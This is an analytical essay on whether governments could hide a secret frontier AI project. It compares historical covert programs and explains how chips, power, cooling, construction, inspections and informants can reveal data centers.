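Satellite coverage has improved since 2021. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, the company Vantor can photograph an important site 15 times a day and make out objects the size of a cutting board. Other satellites locate radio transmitters. Armies have responded with inflatable tanks and aircraft silhouettes painted on runways, and they can still hide things underground. Satellite companies can also withhold images, as Planet did in 2026 when it delayed images of parts of the Middle East by 14 days during the war with Iran.

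### The chipmaking machine in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes the most recent case, a secret Chinese effort to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light to print the tiny circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. A team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, but satellites would have been little help in detecting it because the building's roof hides it from above.

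Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes, and its managers kept teams apart so that few people knew the scope of the work. Recruits at the laboratory worked under false names with matching identity cards.

Parts of the effort were public. China had announced years earlier that it wanted to make its own advanced chips. Government documents advertised signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan for experts working abroad, and a team led by a former ASML scientist filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. These signs revealed the goal but not how close China was to reaching it. In April 2025, after the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

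The account of the prototype relies on anonymous sources, and the Chinese government did not comment. Reuters checked parts of the wider story against patent filings, policy documents and auction listings for old ASML equipment. The prototype could produce the right kind of light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for doing so is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. A later Reuters report says the machine is still years from production. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to its first commercially available chips, so its chief executive may still be right.

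These sources, not the Chinese government, compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The comparison fits in that the state directs the effort and keeps it secret, but the chips would go into phones as well as weapons, and nothing in the report shows that the army runs the project.

### The cases compared

The table measures delay from the approximate start of work, except where noted. For Iran and the silos, it gives the date the public found out, though foreign governments probably knew earlier.

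| Program | What the state mainly hid | What gave it away | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Existence and purpose | Spies and missing journal papers | Soviet Union, but not Germany | Almost none |
| First Soviet bomb | Progress | Radioactive dust | US Air Force | 4 years, or 5 days after the test |
| Biopreparat | Purpose | A defector | Britain | Over 15 years |
| Iraqi enrichment | Existence | A defector and postwar inspections | UN inspectors | About 9 years |
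| Natanz | Existence | An exile group | The public | About 2 years |
| Fordow | Existence | Foreign intelligence | US, Britain and France | About 3 years |
| Chinese silos | Existence | Commercial satellite pictures | Civilian analysts | About a year or less |
| Chinese EUV prototype | Progress | Insiders | Reuters | 6 years, or under a year after completion |

Once satellite surveillance began, construction sites were detected fastest. Biopreparat stayed secret longest because it had a believable civilian explanation for its visible buildings.

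### Programs missing from the list

All eight programs in the table came to light. The table can't include programs that nobody has found, and the number of those is unknown, so it can't be used to estimate how often concealment works.

The delays are misleading for the same reason. Suppose that outsiders have a 10 percent chance each year of discovering any given secret program. The average program then stays hidden for ten years. But five years after a group of programs began, outsiders will have found only 41 percent of them, after an average of less than three years. Today's list is missing the programs from the 2020s that are hard to detect.

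The problem is smaller for older programs, because archives open and retired officials write memoirs. Another effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project in the 1940s would probably have surfaced by now. Smaller secrets can last much longer. Seborer's spying, for example, became public only after 74 years.

Some governments also reveal their own secrets. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and took them apart before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in 1993. Other governments had strongly suspected a weapons program since the 1970s, but they might never have learned how many bombs South Africa had built if he had said nothing.

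The choice of cases is also skewed toward countries that American and British intelligence services watched because they already distrusted them: the Soviet Union, Iraq, Iran and China. A program in a country that nobody suspected would probably have stayed secret longer. The United States and China would certainly watch each other for a secret AGI project, so these cases are more relevant to them than to a smaller state.

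The table also leaves out false alarms, in which outsiders believed they had found a program that did not exist. After missing so much in Iraq before 1991, American intelligence concluded in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and making germ weapons. Invading troops found neither. A government that fears a secret AGI project could easily make the same mistake.

### Size, purpose and human sources

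Whether a secret project is exposed depends less on the size of its workforce than on how many people understand its purpose and have both a reason and an opportunity to tell a foreigner. Half a million people worked on the American atomic bomb without German intelligence noticing, and tens of thousands worked for Biopreparat for over 15 years before one of its directors defected.

If 1,000 people know what a project is for, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling a foreign government in any year, the chance that at least one will tell is about 10 percent a year. With 10,000 such people, it rises to 63 percent. The Soviet Union kept the individual chance very low by watching its scientists and restricting their travel. This would be harder in an American project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who expects top engineers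 to join a startup if the government tells them to live somewhere remote.

Large buildings are harder to hide than large workforces. Since satellites became common, states have struggled to conceal the construction of big sites above ground, and AI data centers are big sites. But unlike Biopreparat's factories, the silos and Natanz had few plausible innocent explanations once analysts found them. If a site could serve either civilians or the army, a picture of it doesn't show which, so a state that wants to hide a military program will do better to give it a civilian purpose than to hide the building.

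Human sources were the best evidence of a project's purpose in these cases, but governments often could not tell whether to believe them. Beria distrusted accurate reports from his British spies. Western governments believed an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories. The United States used his claim to argue for war in 2003, and he later admitted making it up. Informants were most useful when someone could check their claims. In Iraq in 1991 and at Natanz, they told inspectors where to look, and the inspectors could then visit the sites.

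## Which signs a frontier AI project shows from outside

A frontier AI project needs chips, electricity, cooling equipment and buildings, all of which outsiders can watch for. Chip sales show roughly how much computing power a country could have, while grid connections and cooling equipment show roughly how much one site has. Construction gives a year or more of warning before a site opens. None of these signs shows what the computers are working on.

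### Chips

Outsiders know where to start counting advanced AI chips because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. A country could hide where its chips went more easily than it could hide a chipmaker comparable to TSMC.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, relies mainly on company accounts to estimate who owns the chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides that revenue among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's reported equipment spending. For countries, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* offers a database of chip imports that draws on customs records.

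According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This is not very reassuring, since a million H100s would nearly equal the largest AI data center in the world, but the missing chips are probably spread among many small owners.

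Large orders also tend to leak. TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan. The same people said that the chips would be used to answer users' requests and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train models on them, which outsiders could not have learned from the order alone.

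### Electricity

A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts (MW), as much as 5,500 American homes use, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 120 MW. The owner has to take this much power from the grid or generate it on the site, and outsiders can detect signs of either.

A grid connection needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. In the United States, a substation is usually an open gray lot full of metal frames, which is easy to spot from above. In July 2024, Memphis's public utility published an annotated satellite image showing the planned power supply for xAI's Colossus data center, including a 150 MW substation. A third substation of about the same size later appeared in satellite images. Observers could estimate from its size that it would also supply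 about 150 MW, and the utility's statements roughly confirmed this, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recounts.

Companies that cannot wait for the grid install gas turbines, which have tall exhaust stacks. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put the turbines for its next site, Colossus 2, across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

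Electricity records are less useful for finding an unknown site. A data center, unlike an office, draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Scher and Thiergart are also skeptical because a state could avoid the civilian grid. They note that an American naval reactor produces tens of megawatts of electricity, and in some cases more than a hundred.

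### Cooling and construction

AI chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. Cooling towers are large blocks with a few fans several meters across, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans. Analysts can recognize most of a data center's equipment in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel, but they need about 30 centimeters or better to count the small fans.

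According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI identifies data centers by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation in the same place. A warehouse can be as big and flat-roofed, but it has trucks and loading bays along its edges. Some data centers lack the main clue, visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, though Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter.

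Construction is easier to follow than operation because it changes so much ground. The Federation of American Scientists compared pictures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by Khazna, the company building it. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, the site already had two fenced construction yards, though nothing about them indicated a data center. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open between July and September 2025 but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

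The Ajman claim was exaggerated to impress investors and customers, not to deceive a foreign government. Still, a state that declared its data centers could expect foreigners to check the dates it gave.

### Working out one site's computing power

Epoch uses photographs to estimate how many chips a data center holds, starting with the cooling equipment. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using a formula based on the size and cooling capacity of hundreds of commercial products, Epoch estimates that the towers have a total capacity of 210.5 MW.

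A permit provided an unusually good check on the estimate made from the picture. It listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule, three gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The flow therefore implies 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within one percent of that estimate.

Epoch then estimates the IT power, meaning the power that the computers themselves use:

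IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts each building at 79 MW of IT power, well under half of what seven towers could cool. Google may have installed spare cooling or planned for hotter chips. Either way, the towers show only the most a building could run, so estimating how much it is running takes other evidence.

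The last step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server. Epoch rarely knows which chips are inside, so it assumes the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months before the building opened. For Omaha, this means several generations of Google's own chips. Together, the three finished buildings have 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Google began clearing the land in November 2021, and the buildings opened in April 2024, November 2024 and June 2026. Epoch expects two more in 2028, which would raise the total to 904,000 H100-equivalents.

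Epoch thinks its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Omaha, that means between about 170 and 330 MW. Larger errors happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was far too much for a building of that size.

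The number of chips is less certain than the power. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the same three Omaha buildings held about 140,000 H100-equivalents. By September it had raised its estimate for those buildings by 42 percent.

### How much of the world's compute Epoch has found

When Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025, the listed sites held an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the share was 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent.

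Most of the other half is not hidden. Epoch misses it because it concentrates on the largest sites, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and started with the United States. Epoch is a small nonprofit, and it tripled its coverage in a year by looking at more places. An intelligence agency with its own satellites could presumably do much better.

But Epoch usually has a tip before it looks. It learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi, then searched pictures of one county until it found cleared land and buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. It has found some sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio that it noticed while looking for one of Meta's. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch's coverage is therefore good evidence that outsiders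 can measure a site once they know roughly where it is, but weaker evidence that they would find one whose owner never mentioned it.

### A fixed project shrinks while the frontier grows

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work AI chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, chips would do about 10.5 times as much work per watt after five years. Computing that takes 100,000 H100s and 120 MW today would then need about 11 MW, which is within the range of an ordinary data center and would not attract attention.

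The three buildings in Omaha illustrate this trend. They have the same estimated power, but the first holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened 27 months later, holds about 111,000. Computing capacity at the same power therefore grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. These figures don't independently confirm the trend, because Epoch infers which chips a building holds partly from its opening date.

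The largest sites have grown much faster than chips have improved. In September 2024 the largest was the first Colossus, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. It is now Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has somewhat less computing power but draws more electricity, 1,037 MW. Epoch finds that the records for computing power and electrical power at one site have doubled every seven and ten months, respectively. The growth in electrical power matters more for visibility, because the largest site needs about 2.3 times as much power each year even though its chips are more efficient.

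This growth can't continue for long. After five more years, a single site would need about 66,000 MW, six times New York City's peak demand. If frontier projects stopped growing while chips kept improving, they would become easier to hide.

How much a secret project would need depends on its goal, and companies do not publish the computing power behind their newest models. The largest training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose that training uses 40 percent of an H100's top speed of 10^15 operations a second. A site with 100,000 H100s would then need about 145 days to repeat the run:

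5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 12.5 million seconds

Colossus 2 could do it in 13 days. The smaller site could therefore reproduce a leading 2025 model, but it would fall behind a rival at the frontier because developers there run many experiments for each finished model and also use AI agents in their research.

### The United States and China

Outsiders can learn a lot about American data centers from public records. Local governments post building, water and air permits online, and an air permit for diesel generators usually lists the number of generators and the power of each. Tax agreements, grid operators and company executives provide more information. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six estimates of the power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Much of this information exists because American officials wanted to control pollution. A president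 who classified a project could probably keep some of it off the internet.

Analysts of Chinese sites have fewer documents and depend more on pictures. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone's buildings had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably did not contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

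Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite images to check whether the four buildings were running, looking for vapor above the towers and colored "ghosts" around the fans. These blurs appear when a fan spins because a satellite can record different colors a fraction of a second apart. By August 2026 three of the buildings seemed to be operating. For the fourth, the paper relied on a local government notice that the building's owner had filed for completion in September.

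Cottier and Bye estimate that the working buildings hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, but the figure could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this site. One of them, which Epoch AI calls *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, has an estimated 123,000, and Epoch can say only that the chips possibly belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It can also be unclear who uses a site outside China. Epoch marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative.

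Their search covered the main Chinese data center regions, so it could have missed a site somewhere else. Chinese companies advertise many of their projects. For example, the energy company Envision announced that its new campus in Ulanqab had room for up to a million AI chips, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. But a secret project would not be announced. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* only expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of China's total computing power.

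A site that uses China's weaker chips needs more power and cooling for the same computing power. This makes it easier to detect from outside, which partly makes up for the missing paperwork. The last column of the table is Epoch's estimate of each site's IT power divided by its estimate of the site's computing power.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
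| Google Omaha, first building (2024) | 79 MW | 40,000 | 198 MW |
| Google Omaha, third building (2026) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 71 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 85 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 210 MW |

A Chinese project that used Huawei's chips would need about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. It would also have trouble getting enough chips, because matching Colossus 2 would take nearly 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold about 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. A project with imported or smuggled Nvidia chips would be smaller and harder to see, so Americans who worry about a secret Chinese program have another reason to care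 where those chips go.

### How large a site must be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centers above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller data centers usually don't have cooling towers and instead use the sort of air-cooled equipment also found at hospitals and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW cluster of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

The 10 MW figure relies heavily on one test of a computer program that sorted satellite pictures. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. However, recognizing a data center in a picture is much easier than finding one in a country, and the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a state could hide a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents and perhaps even one of 100,000, though they think hiding the larger one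 would be difficult.

For a new site above ground, about 100 MW is a more cautious threshold, since Epoch warns that it misses many smaller sites. Building a larger site means clearing land, connecting or generating as much power as a small city uses, and installing rows of cooling equipment, usually over about two years. A state could not plausibly count on a rival government missing all of this in a search with its own satellites. The threshold applies only to hiding a site's existence. It does not cover a site whose owner acknowledges it but lies about its use, or a project that a state divides among many smaller buildings.

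Today's largest sites are about ten times the threshold, so a state could not expect to hide one. A site just under the threshold could hold about 48,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency, or about 140,000 at the efficiency of Google's newest building in Omaha. If chips keep improving at the same rate, a 100 MW site built in 2031 could hold more than a million H100-equivalents, about as many as Colossus 2 has now.

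## What could still be hidden, and how it might be found

Outsiders can find a large data center and estimate how many chips it holds without learning who uses them. Epoch AI says on its website that even with a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it", as 404 Media reported. AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and sometimes keep the arrangement for a particular site secret. An army could probably hide its use of a data center in the same way.

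Epoch's analysts are mapping an industry rather than trying to detect cheating. Researchers who study verification assume a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and billions more on defeating the checks. Scher and Thiergart had such a government in mind when they surveyed ways to verify agreements about AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into six layers, each of which might in principle be enough on its own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing a ban on certain AI research. One threat Scher considers is "a secret Manhattan Project for ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

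These researchers had binding limits on AI in mind. A declaration would need fewer checks, because a government that had promised only to report its frontier projects would have to prove that its report was true and complete, but not that its models were safe. To check completeness, Baker and colleagues would look for both hidden chips and unreported use of known ones, the two suspicions that Marsh separates. A sensible cheat would choose whichever was less likely to be detected. If outsiders had a 90 percent chance of spotting a hidden site but only a 20 percent chance of spotting secret work at a known one, the cheat would use the known site, and the chance of detection would be 20 percent.

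### Four ways to hide a project

A government could put the whole project at a secret site, such as underground or in a disguised building. This would hide everything about the project, because rivals who don't know it exists can't ask what it is for or how far along it is. But if they found the site, the government would have no innocent explanation for leaving a huge data center off its list. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verification.

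A state can also hide a project's existence by dividing the work among many small sites. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, which favors a single site, but developers have learned to link sites that are far apart. Google trained early versions of its Gemini model across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state spreading 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000 each, and they think a government would happily pay 30 percent more for the concealment. Using more sites does make it more likely that outsiders will notice one. If each of the 20 had a 5 percent chance of attracting suspicion in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. But an analyst who found one would see only 5,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building, which would be very weak evidence of a larger project.

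A government could declare a data center, and perhaps even report its true size, but lie about its use, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat's factories. This would hide the purpose and progress of secret work at the site. China would have many sites to choose from. According to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government counted more than 250 AI data centers that the country had built or announced by mid-2024.

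A project with much better methods might need so little computing power that there would be hardly anything to find. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique could reliably find every cluster of that size. Such clusters can keep the research secret, but not a frontier model built from it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone still has to run large tests.

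Catching up also gets easier over time. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate, now two years old, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Together with the 1.6-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency, that would cut the electricity needed almost fivefold a year, so a project that takes 120 MW today would take about 1 MW in three years. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system could keep a fixed level of ability out of reach forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI development, so that other countries have time to prepare defenses before the newest abilities spread.

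### Following chips, parts and power

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. At the time of their writing, fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start there. Owners would register their chips, inspectors would check a random sample at each data center, and cameras would show whether anyone moved chips between visits.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a state has registered 100,000 chips at one site and secretly moved 2,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 150 chips picked at random from the register has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^150). This method can't detect chips that were never registered. Companies had installed millions of AI chips before any registration scheme existed, and a country that makes its own chips could leave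 some unregistered unless inspectors also watched its factories.

Chips might eventually report their own location. A server at a known place would send a chip a signal and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip of one millisecond or less means the chip is within about 100 kilometers of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted that key could make a different chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would resist a capable government's attempts to extract the key.

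A data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, and the public statements or private records of companies that supply them could point to a site that no government has declared. Baker and colleagues rate supplier records, satellite pictures and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get around each of them. Trying to do so might still expose the state. For example, it could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but very few companies have ever done that, and their employees could talk.

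Intelligence agencies could also search the power grid for large unexplained loads. Such a load justifies a closer look at the site, but it does not reveal what is using the electricity. This method helps little if the state can give a believable explanation for the load.

### Whether scale defeats secrecy

Katzke and Futerman think a state probably could not hide a superintelligence project, given the energy, buildings and researchers it would need. But Dylan Patel, an analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that China could hide the chips for such a project in an existing factory that already draws enormous amounts of electricity, such as a steelworks. In his scenario, Xi Jinping becomes convinced that more computing power is the way to better AI and gathers the country's chips in one place.

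Patel rightly points out that the factory already has its substation, and the grid company would see an old customer using roughly the usual amount of electricity. Analysts who look for new data centers by their power supply would therefore see nothing new. Cooling equipment, fences and guards would not stand out either, because heavy industry also needs them.

The disguise is weaker in other respects. A steelworks that diverted its power to computers would have to make less steel, so fewer trains would bring ore and coal, and its furnaces would look cooler in infrared images. But China has a great many steelworks, and someone would have to be watching the right one to notice these changes.

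The chips would be harder to explain. If each performed like Huawei's 910C, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 135,000 chips, or roughly 15 percent of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Chinese AI companies are short of chips and would probably notice if that many disappeared. Foreign analysts who compare Huawei's output with its known customers might too. A larger supply of Chinese chips would make such a diversion easier to overlook.

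Katzke and Futerman's conclusion could still hold if Patel is right, since they count researchers and buildings as well as energy. But in that case a rival should rely less on satellite pictures and grid data, and more on chip counts and informants.

### The military complex outside Beijing

A large construction site near Beijing has already prompted a public accusation of a secret military AGI project. The Financial Times reported on the site on 30 January 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. The widely repeated parts of the newspaper's story did not mention AGI, and somebody else made that connection later.

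Some of what the newspaper reported was directly observed. Its satellite images came from the company Planet Labs, as Construction Briefing notes, and showed building work on a site of about 1,500 acres roughly 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing, with at least 100 cranes and deep excavations. According to Asia Times, security guards stopped reporters who tried to get close, and a local shopkeeper told the reporters it was a military area. The Tribune's *Satellite images reveal China's wartime military complex in Beijing* adds that signs warned against drones and photography, but that nobody had observed a military presence there.

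Analysts inferred the bunkers from the excavations. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, saw "several possible underground facilities" joined by possible passages, and said that a fuller assessment would take more data. A former US intelligence official thought the complex would replace China's Cold War command center in the Western Hills. Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* quotes Dennis Wilder, who once led the CIA's analysis of China, as saying that the complex, if confirmed, would signal an ambition to fight a nuclear war. But Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher in Taipei, told reporters that it looked more like an administrative center or a large training base. Specialists disagreed about the site before anyone linked it to AI.

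The AGI theory comes from Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council who edits a newsletter on China and Russia. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster argues that a command center would justify heavy security, that the site has room for a giant data center, and that a nearby lake could cool it and partly mask its heat. Webster acknowledges that a "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public sign of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government running a covert program would hide the signs. That is true, but it makes the theory impossible to refute. Kuiken's assumption that China keeps its best work secret has the same flaw.

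The argument from size is also mistaken. Meta acquired about 2,250 acres for its planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, 1.5 times the area of the site near Beijing. Webster calls the Beijing site far bigger, but his figure for Meta's campus, about 92 acres, is the floor space of the buildings (four million square feet). The lake is a better argument, but only if the data center is modest or the lake is big, because a 100 MW data center gives off enough heat in one day to warm two million cubic meters of water by one degree Celsius.

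A secret data center could lie under the site near Beijing, as it could under any large guarded building site. New power lines, cooling equipment or deliveries of servers would make the theory much more likely. Without them, a government could start by asking for an explanation, the mildest response that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous findings. They suggest moving on to a focused investigation, and then to more intrusive checks, only if the answer is unsatisfactory. When the story broke, the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the details".

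Military sites are a bad place for AI data centers if a state wants others to believe its declaration. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting them there because verification would become much harder. A government can have good reasons to keep foreigners out of a command center, so others can't tell from a refusal whether it is also hiding chips.

### Checking what a known site is doing

Inspectors who get inside a data center can count its chips and compare the building with its plans. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear plants, partly to check for hidden rooms or pipes. But inspectors cannot tell what servers are computing by looking at them. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe are technical ways to find this out.

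One method is to have the chips use their built-in security features to record their own work. The record could show that a particular model came from particular code and data, without inspectors seeing either. This would reveal more than any other method, if the chips were secure. But independent researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a government would have more money, as well as physical possession of the hardware. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

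Separate devices can also copy a sample of the data that chips send one another, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner reported. Both sides can examine these devices beforehand for hidden functions. The most thorough version would need changes to the proprietary networking hardware around the chips.

The remaining technical layer relies on sensors that measure things like power use. Inspectors estimate how much computing the site has done, subtract the work its owner has reported, and see how much is left. They can also repeat random pieces of the reported work on computers they trust, to check that the owner did it. The estimate of total computing is never exact, and a small error matters more at a large site. If inspectors could account for computing only to within 5 percent, a site as large as Colossus 2 could keep about 55,000 H100-equivalents running unreported work.

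Power use alone is a poor guide to whether chips are training a model or answering users' requests. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity and answering requests uses 20 percent. A state could disguise training as the other kind of work by running it at half speed. The job would take twice as long or need twice as many chips, but a government might accept that.

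None of this equipment was ready for use against a hostile state when Baker and colleagues wrote, and they expected that a capable cheater would get around it until much more research was done. Even a perfect version would show only that a site did the work its owner reported, not whether an army would later use the finished model.

### People who know

The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They require no new technology, so governments could begin using them almost at once. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

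Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, leaving out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the project each year, as assumed earlier, a project the size of GPT-4 would have about a 3 percent chance of exposure per year, and one the size of Gemini about 12 percent.

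Rewards and protection could make informants considerably more likely to come forward. If each person's chance of informing rose to 1 in 1,000 per year, even a team the size of GPT-4's would have a 25 percent chance of producing an informant each year. Scher bases the idea on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An informant on a state project would risk much more than a banker does, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the whole family. A foreign government could offer asylum on its own, but it would need the host country's help to arrange regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for an employer to silence people.

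Interviews can expose a secret project even when no one intends to reveal it, because the people hiding it have to keep their lies consistent and may slip under questioning. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not shown that they screen people reliably.

The same treaty offers the strongest precedent for searching a suspected site. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country. The host may not refuse, although it may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No country has used this right. Scher proposes similar international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted in advance.

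A leader can also make informants more likely to come forward. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. Scher proposes that heads of government announce that taking part in a secret frontier project is a serious offense, even if a superior orders it. Although the announcement would not verify anything, an engineer with doubts would know the official position, and rivals could see the leader state it.

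All these methods get weaker as projects need fewer people. A state can restrict the secret to a small group and watch its members closely. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, and Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement is in force. Baker and colleagues reply that leaders, builders and maintenance crews would remain. But the builders might have little to reveal, since most of those at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know what they were building.

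### What outsiders can learn without the host's consent

A declaration might include no inspections at all, so it matters which of these methods a rival could use anyway.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss | Works without the host's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Large sites and new construction | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is for | Yes |
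| Supplier records | Chips and equipment that are unaccounted for | Parts made at home or smuggled | Yes, if the suppliers are abroad |
| Power-grid analysis | Large unexplained loads | Loads with an industrial explanation | Partly |
| National intelligence | Existence, purpose and progress | Small, closely watched groups | Yes |
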